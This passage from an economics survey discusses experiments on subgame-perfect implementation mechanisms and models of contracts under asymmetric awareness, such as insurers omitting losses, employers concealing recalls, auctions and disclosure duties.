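Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found a different weakness that appears even when everyone knows the good's value. An earlier version, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), describes the main experiment in detail. Students at the University of Melbourne played buyers and sellers in 2009, with the values, effort costs, prices and fines given above. Buyers could announce any multiple of 20 from 100 to 300, so they could also tell small lies, such as 240 instead of 260. Each student played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In ten further rounds, either partner could opt out of the challenge procedure beforehand.

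In theory, every seller should have chosen high effort and every buyer should have told the truth. In the first ten rounds, sellers chose high effort 57% of the time. After high effort, 54% of buyers understated the value by 60 or less. Sellers challenged fewer than 30% of such lies. They had good reason not to, because when they challenged a lie after high effort, buyers rejected the counter-offer in 43 of 52 cases, although the buyers would have earned more by accepting.

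The fines made the procedure worse than having none. Each pair's combined earnings averaged 7, compared with a predicted 140 with the procedure and 90 without it. When partners could opt out, at least one did so in 65% of pairs. Buyers opted out much more often than sellers, who could protect themselves by choosing low effort and never challenging.

Fehr and colleagues explain the rejections as retaliation. Suppose a buyer announces 240 for a good worth 260, and the seller challenges. The buyer has already lost 250 and can gain 15 by buying the good at 245. But rejecting the offer leaves the seller with a loss of 250 instead of a gain of 495. The buyer therefore gives up 15 to cost the seller 745, so even a mild desire for revenge is enough to make rejection worthwhile. Random mistakes don't explain the pattern, because they would also have led buyers to accept many counter-offers that they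 should have rejected.

A seller who expects retaliation has little reason to challenge a small lie. Here, a challenge earns the seller 495 if the buyer accepts it and −250 otherwise, while doing nothing earns 175. Challenging therefore has the higher expected earnings only if the buyer accepts more than 57% of the time. Buyers accepted 17% of justified challenges after high effort, and most sellers correctly expected a rejection.

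Two obvious fixes didn't solve the problem. One lowered every price by 20 to make honesty more attractive to buyers. According to Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), small lies after high effort fell to 16%, and 75% of sellers chose high effort. But buyers still rejected about 80% of justified challenges, and some overstated the value because they feared that sellers would challenge even truthful reports. Pairs lost an average of 7.9 in the first five rounds and earned 97.9 in the next five, slightly more than the 90 they could have expected without the procedure. When the other fix reduced the fine, buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time and rejected 65% of the counter-offers that followed small lies. In both versions, only about a third of pairs kept the procedure when they could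 opt out.

A more successful redesign also uses the seller's resentment. The buyer and the seller announce the value simultaneously. If they disagree, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. An honest seller facing a lying buyer now has a grievance and cannot avoid the fine by not challenging. In the original procedure, a seller who was sure of retaliation would challenge an announcement of 240 only if willing to give up $1.27 for each dollar the buyer lost. With the same prices and fines, the new rule lowers that amount to about 52 cents. Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency under the new mechanism.

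This is encouraging, but the new mechanism is designed for people who retaliate, and the theory behind it allows both parties to announce the same false value in some cases. A designer could instead choose rules under which neither party can hurt the other by misreporting. Fehr and colleagues prove that in this kind of trade, if the payments must balance, such rules amount to a fixed price with at most one party deciding whether to trade. An option to buy the part for 190 is such a rule, and it would be enough here, since the seller would earn 70 from high effort and lose 30 from low effort. But if the seller's production cost can vary as well as the buyer's value, neither party can be left to decide, and the seller has no reason to spend money making the part more valuable to the buyer.

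### Payoffs that nobody foresees

If people behaved as the theory assumes, Maskin and Tirole's contracts would satisfy an omniscient designer. They would also reward effort made before the state is known. Piermont does not attempt this, and takes what each party knows as given. Maskin and Tirole's contracts need no advance description of contingencies or actions, but the parties must foresee every possible payoff and how likely it is.

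That assumption suits someone who knows they can't foresee everything. Dekel and colleagues discuss a related idea of Fishburn's, in which a state is a list of what each available act would pay. With three acts and five possible payoffs, there are 5³ = 125 states, and nobody has to know what would cause any of them. They consider this a natural way for a fully rational person to allow for gaps in their knowledge. But to infer the person's probabilities from choices, economists would need to know how that person ranks bets on all these lists, and most such bets are too artificial to observe.

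Builders do something similar when they add a reserve for unforeseen costs, and Maskin and Tirole's approach may suit them reasonably well. The approach doesn't help someone who is completely unaware of a possibility that would change the range of payoffs, like the investor who has never thought of a revolution in Haiti.

In the example of the investor and the broker, if the investor could list the payoffs of all nine contracts without knowing what ω and ν stood for, they could promise the broker the contract worth (4, 3) from the start. But the investor knows only the payoffs of the three constant contracts.

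Maskin and Tirole also assume that both parties learn the state without each other's help. If the broker announced the list of feasible contracts and left out the six that depend on the exchange rate, the investor would have to name one of them to challenge the omission. An investor who had never thought of exchange rates could not do so. The procedure can therefore punish a lie that the other party recognises, but it cannot punish a party for leaving out something that only that party has thought of.

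Piermont's procedure requires only voluntary disclosure and a decision maker who is bound by the standing contract. It needs no payoff forecasts or payments, and the absence of fines removes one cause of resentment. But it relies on the expert to accept any proposal at least as good for her as the standing contract. Some experts might refuse a proposal that gave them little and the decision maker a great deal, just as buyers in Melbourne turned down counter-offers that would have earned them 15.

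## Contracts written by the party that is aware of more

The mechanisms of Piermont and of Pram and Schipper depend on someone who wants the better-aware party to reveal contingencies and can reward it for doing so. In many deals nobody has that role because the better-aware party writes the contract, as when an insurer drafts a policy or an employer drafts a job offer. The other party may see nothing wrong with terms that someone aware of everything would call wasteful or exploitative.

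### The loss that the policy leaves out

Filiz-Ozbay (2011), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, studied an insurer who is aware of every possible loss and a buyer who is not. The insurer can make the buyer aware of a loss by mentioning it in the policy. In one example, the buyer owns something worth 1,000 that will lose 100 of its value with probability 0.99 or 900 with probability 0.01. She has never thought of the larger loss, so she regards the loss of 100 as certain. Her utility is the square root of her wealth, so she dislikes risk. The insurer cares only about expected profit.

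If the insurer keeps quiet about the larger loss, he can charge 100 for covering the smaller one. The buyer expects to end up with 900 whether she buys or not, so she is willing to buy. The insurer pays out 99 on average and earns 1. Here is how that policy compares with no insurance, and with a policy that covers both losses for 110:

| | Wealth after loss of 100 | Wealth after loss of 900 | Buyer's expected utility | Insurer's profit |
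|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 900 | 100 | 29.80 | 0 |
| Covers only the loss of 100, for 100 | 900 | 0 | 29.70 | 1 |
| Covers both losses, for 110 | 890 | 890 | 29.83 | 2 |

An omniscient designer would see that full cover at 110 is better for both parties than the narrow policy, and that the narrow policy leaves the buyer worse off than no insurance. As far as the buyer can see, though, the narrow policy is Pareto optimal and leaves her no worse off than going without.

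The insurer would settle for 1 rather than try to earn 2 because the buyer, once she has read about the larger loss, has to decide how likely it is. He could state a probability, but she has no reason to believe him. If she guesses one in a thousand, she will pay only about 101 for full cover, which would cost the insurer 108 on average. Full cover earns him more than silence only if she puts the probability above roughly 0.75%. Filiz-Ozbay proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the insurer mentions nothing new. In such an equilibrium the buyer has nothing to hide, but the insurer gains by revealing less than he knows, so incentive compatibility fails on his side.

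The buyer could also overreact. If she decided that the larger loss had a probability of 99%, she would pay 896 for full cover, and the insurer would make 788. But she ought to find this offer odd, because if the larger loss were that likely, the insurer would earn only 4 from this policy, and he could have earned 99 by keeping quiet and selling her the narrow one. Filiz-Ozbay therefore proposes a consistency test, under which the contract must be the insurer's best choice given what the buyer now believes. The test rules out the premium of 896. It never rules out silence, because a buyer who has learned of nothing new has no reason to question the offer.

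### A recall that the manager has not thought of

In *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster, 2012), a firm's owner hires a manager who has never considered that one of the products might harm people's health and lead to a recall. The owner can arrange to pay the manager nothing if that happens, and the manager will not notice the gap in the contract.

Suppose first that the owner can observe how hard the manager works. The manager insists on a safe wage of 100 and doesn't foresee a recall, which has a probability of 5%. The owner offers 100 in every case the manager foresees and nothing after a recall, so the expected wage is 95. The owner reveals nothing, because if the manager knew about the recall, the manager would want 100 in that case too. An omniscient designer would prefer a wage of 95 with or without a recall, which costs the owner the same on average and spares a risk-averse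 manager the risk. But the manager, unaware of the recall, would reject that offer because it is below 100.

If the owner can't observe effort, the contract also has to make hard work worthwhile for the manager. (Economists call this requirement "incentive compatibility" too.) Recalls are more likely when the manager is careless, so a recall is evidence of carelessness. But the threat of losing pay after a recall can motivate only a manager who has thought of recalls, which gives the owner a reason to mention them.

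Suppose that without this threat, the owner needs risky bonuses that bring average pay to 120 in the cases the manager foresees, and that the threat lowers average pay to 110. For simplicity, assume 110 doesn't vary with the probability of a recall. If a hard-working manager faces a recall 2% of the time, an owner who stays silent pays 0.98 × 120 = 117.6 on average, so the owner mentions the recall. If the figure is 10%, an owner who stays silent pays 108, so the owner says nothing. Auster proves that revealing a contingency is better for the owner than revealing nothing if hard work makes it rare enough. The owner therefore reveals contingencies that are improbable but highly informative about effort.

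The manager sees the contract as incentive compatible and worth accepting. But unless the owner has revealed everything, it gives the manager less than the alternative job would.

### Effort that the employee does not know she can choose

*Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) considers employees who are unaware of something about their own behaviour. An employee may be friendly to customers out of habit, without having thought about how much effort to put into it. She isn't tempted to slack, so the employer can pay her a fixed wage. If the employer makes friendliness an explicit target, the employee will start to weigh the effort it takes, and the employer will have to motivate her with performance pay, which exposes her to risk.

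The employer therefore tells the employee about the choice of effort only if her habitual effort is much too low or much too high. Too much effort is a problem because the wage has to compensate her for it. In one numerical example, effort *a* leads to success with probability *a*/(1 + *a*). The employer would induce an effort of 0.23 from an employee who understood the choice, but does not inform an unaware employee if her habitual effort is between 0.18 and 0.64.

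The fixed wage is not incentive compatible from the standpoint of someone who sees everything, because an employee who discovered that she had a choice would do as little as possible. But it may well be efficient, because if her habits happen to match the ideal, the work gets done and the risk-averse employee bears no risk, which performance pay could not achieve. Insurance had the opposite problem, because the buyer had no reason to change her behaviour but the policy was wasteful.

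Von Thadden and Zhao see no exploitation here, because the wage makes up for the effort the employee's habits take and leaves her as well off as she would be elsewhere. They conclude that a public campaign to inform employees would not help. This relies on their assumption that becoming aware doesn't improve her other options. If she learned that employers valued her friendliness, she might find a job that paid more for it.

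When some employees already know they can slack and the employer cannot tell which ones, they can take the contract meant for the unaware employees and slack. The employer tolerates this if few employees are aware, and otherwise explains the choice to everyone. Unawareness therefore tends to persist where it is common. The aware employees have no reason to tell their colleagues, because their easy terms depend on those colleagues staying unaware.

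### What a seller tells the bidders

Li and Schipper (2024), in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, let the seller charge each bidder an entry fee before the bidders find out what the object is worth to them. One example has two bidders and an object with two characteristics. Each bidder values the first characteristic at anything from 0 to 5 and the second at anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely.

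Suppose the seller tells only one bidder about the second characteristic. The other bidder doesn't realise that the rival will often bid more because of it, and so will pay an entry fee of 0.83. Given how the rival will actually bid, the unaware bidder's expected gain before the fee is 0.45. The seller keeps the difference of 0.38, which Li and Schipper call an *unawareness rent*.

The seller's expected revenue is 3.33 if neither bidder knows of the second characteristic and 4.33 if one does. Telling the other bidder as well would cost the seller the rent of 0.38, but it would raise the object's expected value to the bidder who values it most by 0.44. In this example, the seller therefore does best to tell both bidders, which gives an expected revenue of 4.39.

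Sellers have less reason to mention drawbacks, such as a neighbour's right to cross the land. Li and Schipper show that if the seller chooses optimally what to reveal, any characteristic that stays hidden from a bidder has a negative expected value. A winner who is unaware of it pays more on average than they would have with full awareness. The auction is still incentive compatible for the bidders, but the object may not go to the bidder who would value it most with full awareness, as in Pram and Schipper's second-price example.

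### When the less aware party writes the terms

The party that is aware of more contingencies can shape a contract it doesn't write by choosing which ones to disclose to the other party. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) models an investor who decides which projects a financial expert may choose. States and projects are points on a scale, and the possible states run from 0 to 1. The expert's favourite project is at the same point as the state, and the investor's is higher by *b*. The investor is aware of only some of the states, and the expert can tell her about others before she decides which projects to allow.

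To stop the expert from going too low, the investor bans the projects near the lowest state she is aware of. If the states she is aware of span a range of width *r*, the ban extends in each direction by

min { 2*b*, *b* + *r*/2 }.

With *b* = 0.1, for example, the ban extends by 0.12 if *r* is 0.04, and by 0.2 if *r* is 0.2 or more. An investor who is already aware of a range of at least 2*b* will not widen the ban however much she learns. Telling her everything moves the ban to the bottom of the scale, where it interferes least with the expert, so the expert reveals every state. If the investor is aware of a narrower range, learning about new states can lead her to widen the ban, so the expert may reveal only some of them or none, even though she has more need to hear about them.

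The investor believes her rule gives the expert the right incentives. She allows projects below the banned ones because she thinks the expert will never want them. But in a state she has overlooked, the expert's favourite project may fall just inside the ban, and the expert will choose the nearest project below the ban. Both would have preferred a higher one, so an omniscient designer would consider the result inefficient.

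Auster and Pavoni, in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, reach a related conclusion about an agent who knows of more available actions than the principal does. If the agent leaves the principal unaware of some of them, it is harder for her to steer the agent's choice, so she lets the agent keep more of the gains.

In Francetich and Schipper's model, suppliers don't tell the buyer about possible costs lower than those she has imagined. A supplier with such a cost takes a contract meant for a higher-cost supplier, which pays it well but typically calls for less output than would be efficient. The contracts are incentive compatible for the suppliers the buyer has in mind, but they don't separate out the low-cost supplier she has overlooked.

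Suppliers whose costs are higher than the buyer has imagined tell her so, because otherwise she would offer them nothing worth accepting. If there are three possible costs and she has overlooked only the highest, the two lower-cost types of supplier also want to mention it, because they look better by comparison and earn more. With more than three possible costs, a lower-cost supplier may prefer to keep quiet, because the buyer might concentrate on the high-cost types and no longer offer a contract that suits that supplier.

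### Better information without wider awareness

An insurer can know more than the buyer without being aware of more. Both may have thought of the loss of 900, while only the insurer knows how likely it is. Economists call this the *informed principal* problem. The principal offers the contract, and the agent accepts or rejects it. An agent who knows what the principal might know can treat the offer as a signal. Von Thadden and Zhao describe a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which the employer knows how difficult a task will be for the employee. If the employer offers a large bonus, the employee infers that the task is difficult and may put in less effort.

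Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, showed that the principal can avoid revealing his information through the offer by proposing the same mechanism whatever he knows, and using his information only after the agent has accepted. Maskin and Tirole (1990) found that when the principal's information doesn't directly affect the agent's payoff, the principal does at least as well as he would if the agent already had that information.

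This method of concealment does not work for awareness. If every insurer offered the same menu, and some wanted to cover the loss of 900, the menu would have to mention that loss, and any buyer who read the menu would become aware of it. But an insurer who wants to hide the loss can leave it out, because a buyer who has never thought of such a clause infers nothing from its absence.

Filiz-Ozbay uses a related comparison to distinguish unawareness from a mistaken belief. An unaware buyer may pay 100 for cover against the loss of 100, and then more than 100 for a policy that also covers the loss of 900. A mistaken belief about which of two types of insurer she faces would not explain this. If she were at first sure that her insurer was the type who knows that the larger loss is impossible, she would learn nothing from being offered the wider policy. That type would gladly offer it too, since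 he could collect the higher premium and never have to pay for the larger loss. In Filiz-Ozbay's model the buyer does learn from the offer, because Filiz-Ozbay assumes that insurers cannot make up contingencies.

That assumption matters when the better-aware party makes claims after the contract is signed. In *Unforeseen Contingency and Renegotiation with Asymmetric Information*, a better-informed seller claims that something unforeseen has come up, and the buyer cannot entirely dismiss the claim. If she did not expect surprises when she signed, the parties may renegotiate a contract that had seemed complete and end up with an inefficient one.

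### Competition

A rival has a reason to mention what the first insurer left out. Suppose several insurers offer to cover only the loss of 100, and competition has driven the premium down to 99, which is what they pay out on average. One of them then offers to cover both losses for 109. If the others aren't losing money at 99, the buyer can infer that the loss of 100 has a probability of at most 99%, so the loss of 900 must have a probability of at least 1%. She therefore prefers the wider policy, and the insurer who offered it earns 1 on average.

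Filiz-Ozbay shows that when insurers compete, there is an equilibrium in which they all cover every loss at cost, a premium of 108 in this example. There may also be equilibria in which the buyer remains unaware of some losses. But if at least one overlooked loss is as bad for her as the losses she foresees, competing insurers who all offer the same policy will mention something she was unaware of. In Auster's model, competition between employers leads to full awareness and gives the whole surplus to the manager.

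Competition doesn't lead firms to inform consumers if those who learn the truth prefer to stay where they are. Auster contrasts these results with a model by Gabaix and Laibson in which some consumers overlook expensive extras. A firm could point out its competitors' extras, but consumers who become aware of them can avoid them and keep enjoying the low price that unaware customers subsidize. The firm therefore gains nothing by informing them. Competition can also create too much awareness. Ostrizek (2014), in *Essays on contract theory with unawareness*, finds that competing employers may make productive employees aware more often than is efficient, which is plausible if the employees were working well out of habit.

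### Offers that look too good

Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, give an example in which a university recruits a professor. The usual contract includes housing and is worth 1 to each side. The university can also offer a special position that seems to be worth 2 to the professor, who is unaware that the university could then withdraw the housing. If she accepts and it withdraws the housing, the university gets 2 and she gets 0, less than the 1 she could have had elsewhere.

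The two payoffs add up to 2 under every contract, so an omniscient designer would call the outcome efficient even though the university has deceived the professor. The contract is not individually rational, but only someone who knows about the housing can see that.

The professor might still become suspicious because, as far as she can tell, the special position is worth 0 to the university, while the usual contract would have given it 1. She may conclude that the offer is a trap or that the university has made a mistake. If she thinks the offer is a trap with probability ρ, and expects to get 0 from a trap, accepting is worth 2(1 − ρ) to her. She accepts if ρ is at most ½, so traps work best where people think they are rare.

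Chen and Zhao also let her investigate before she signs. If investigating enough to find a trap with probability *c* lowers her payoff by *c*²/2, her best choice is *c* = ρ. She now considers the offer as long as ρ is below about 0.59, but the university risks losing her. If its payoff without her would be −1, it sets the trap only if ρ is at most ⅓.

Suspicion doesn't help the less aware party when an exploitative contract looks ordinary. The insurer who leaves out the loss of 900 appears to be making a normal offer. Auster finds that the owner's best contract usually looks ordinary too. For that, the manager only has to believe that the owner makes no loss and is right to want hard work.

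Suspicion can even weaken competition. Suppose the manager thinks several employers are breaking even, but they are making a profit because they pay nothing after a recall. If one of them offered higher wages without mentioning the recall, the manager would think that employer was making a loss and, if suspicious, would reject the offer. Auster shows that with only a few employers, the manager may remain unaware for this reason. With enough of them, each one's share of the profit is so small that it would gain by revealing the possibility of a recall to attract the manager.

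### Duties to disclose

Li and Schipper note that sellers of property in the United States must disclose certain issues by law, but others only if the buyer asks. A duty to disclose only when asked is of little use to unaware buyers, who won't know to ask. A duty to disclose without being asked works better, although it covers only the issues lawmakers have thought of.

In Li and Schipper's model, a duty to give full information about anything the seller mentions can encourage the seller to mention drawbacks. Suppose two bidders value an object equally except for a characteristic that, independently for each of them, is equally likely to add 3 or subtract 4. If the seller mentions it and the bidders learn nothing more, each lowers their estimate by 0.5, so the seller would rather keep quiet. If each bidder also learns their own value, the probability that at least one of them gains 3 is ¾.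 The highest value then rises on average by 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which the seller can collect through entry fees. If the characteristic also lowers the expected highest value, the seller keeps quiet despite the duty.

Filiz-Ozbay discusses the doctrine of concealment, which courts can use afterwards to protect a policyholder whose insurer deliberately left something out. The policyholder has to prove what the insurer had in mind when drafting the policy, which is difficult. Requiring a clause that says the policy excludes everything it doesn't list wouldn't help either, because a buyer who sees every loss she has ever thought of on the list will conclude that the clause excludes nothing.
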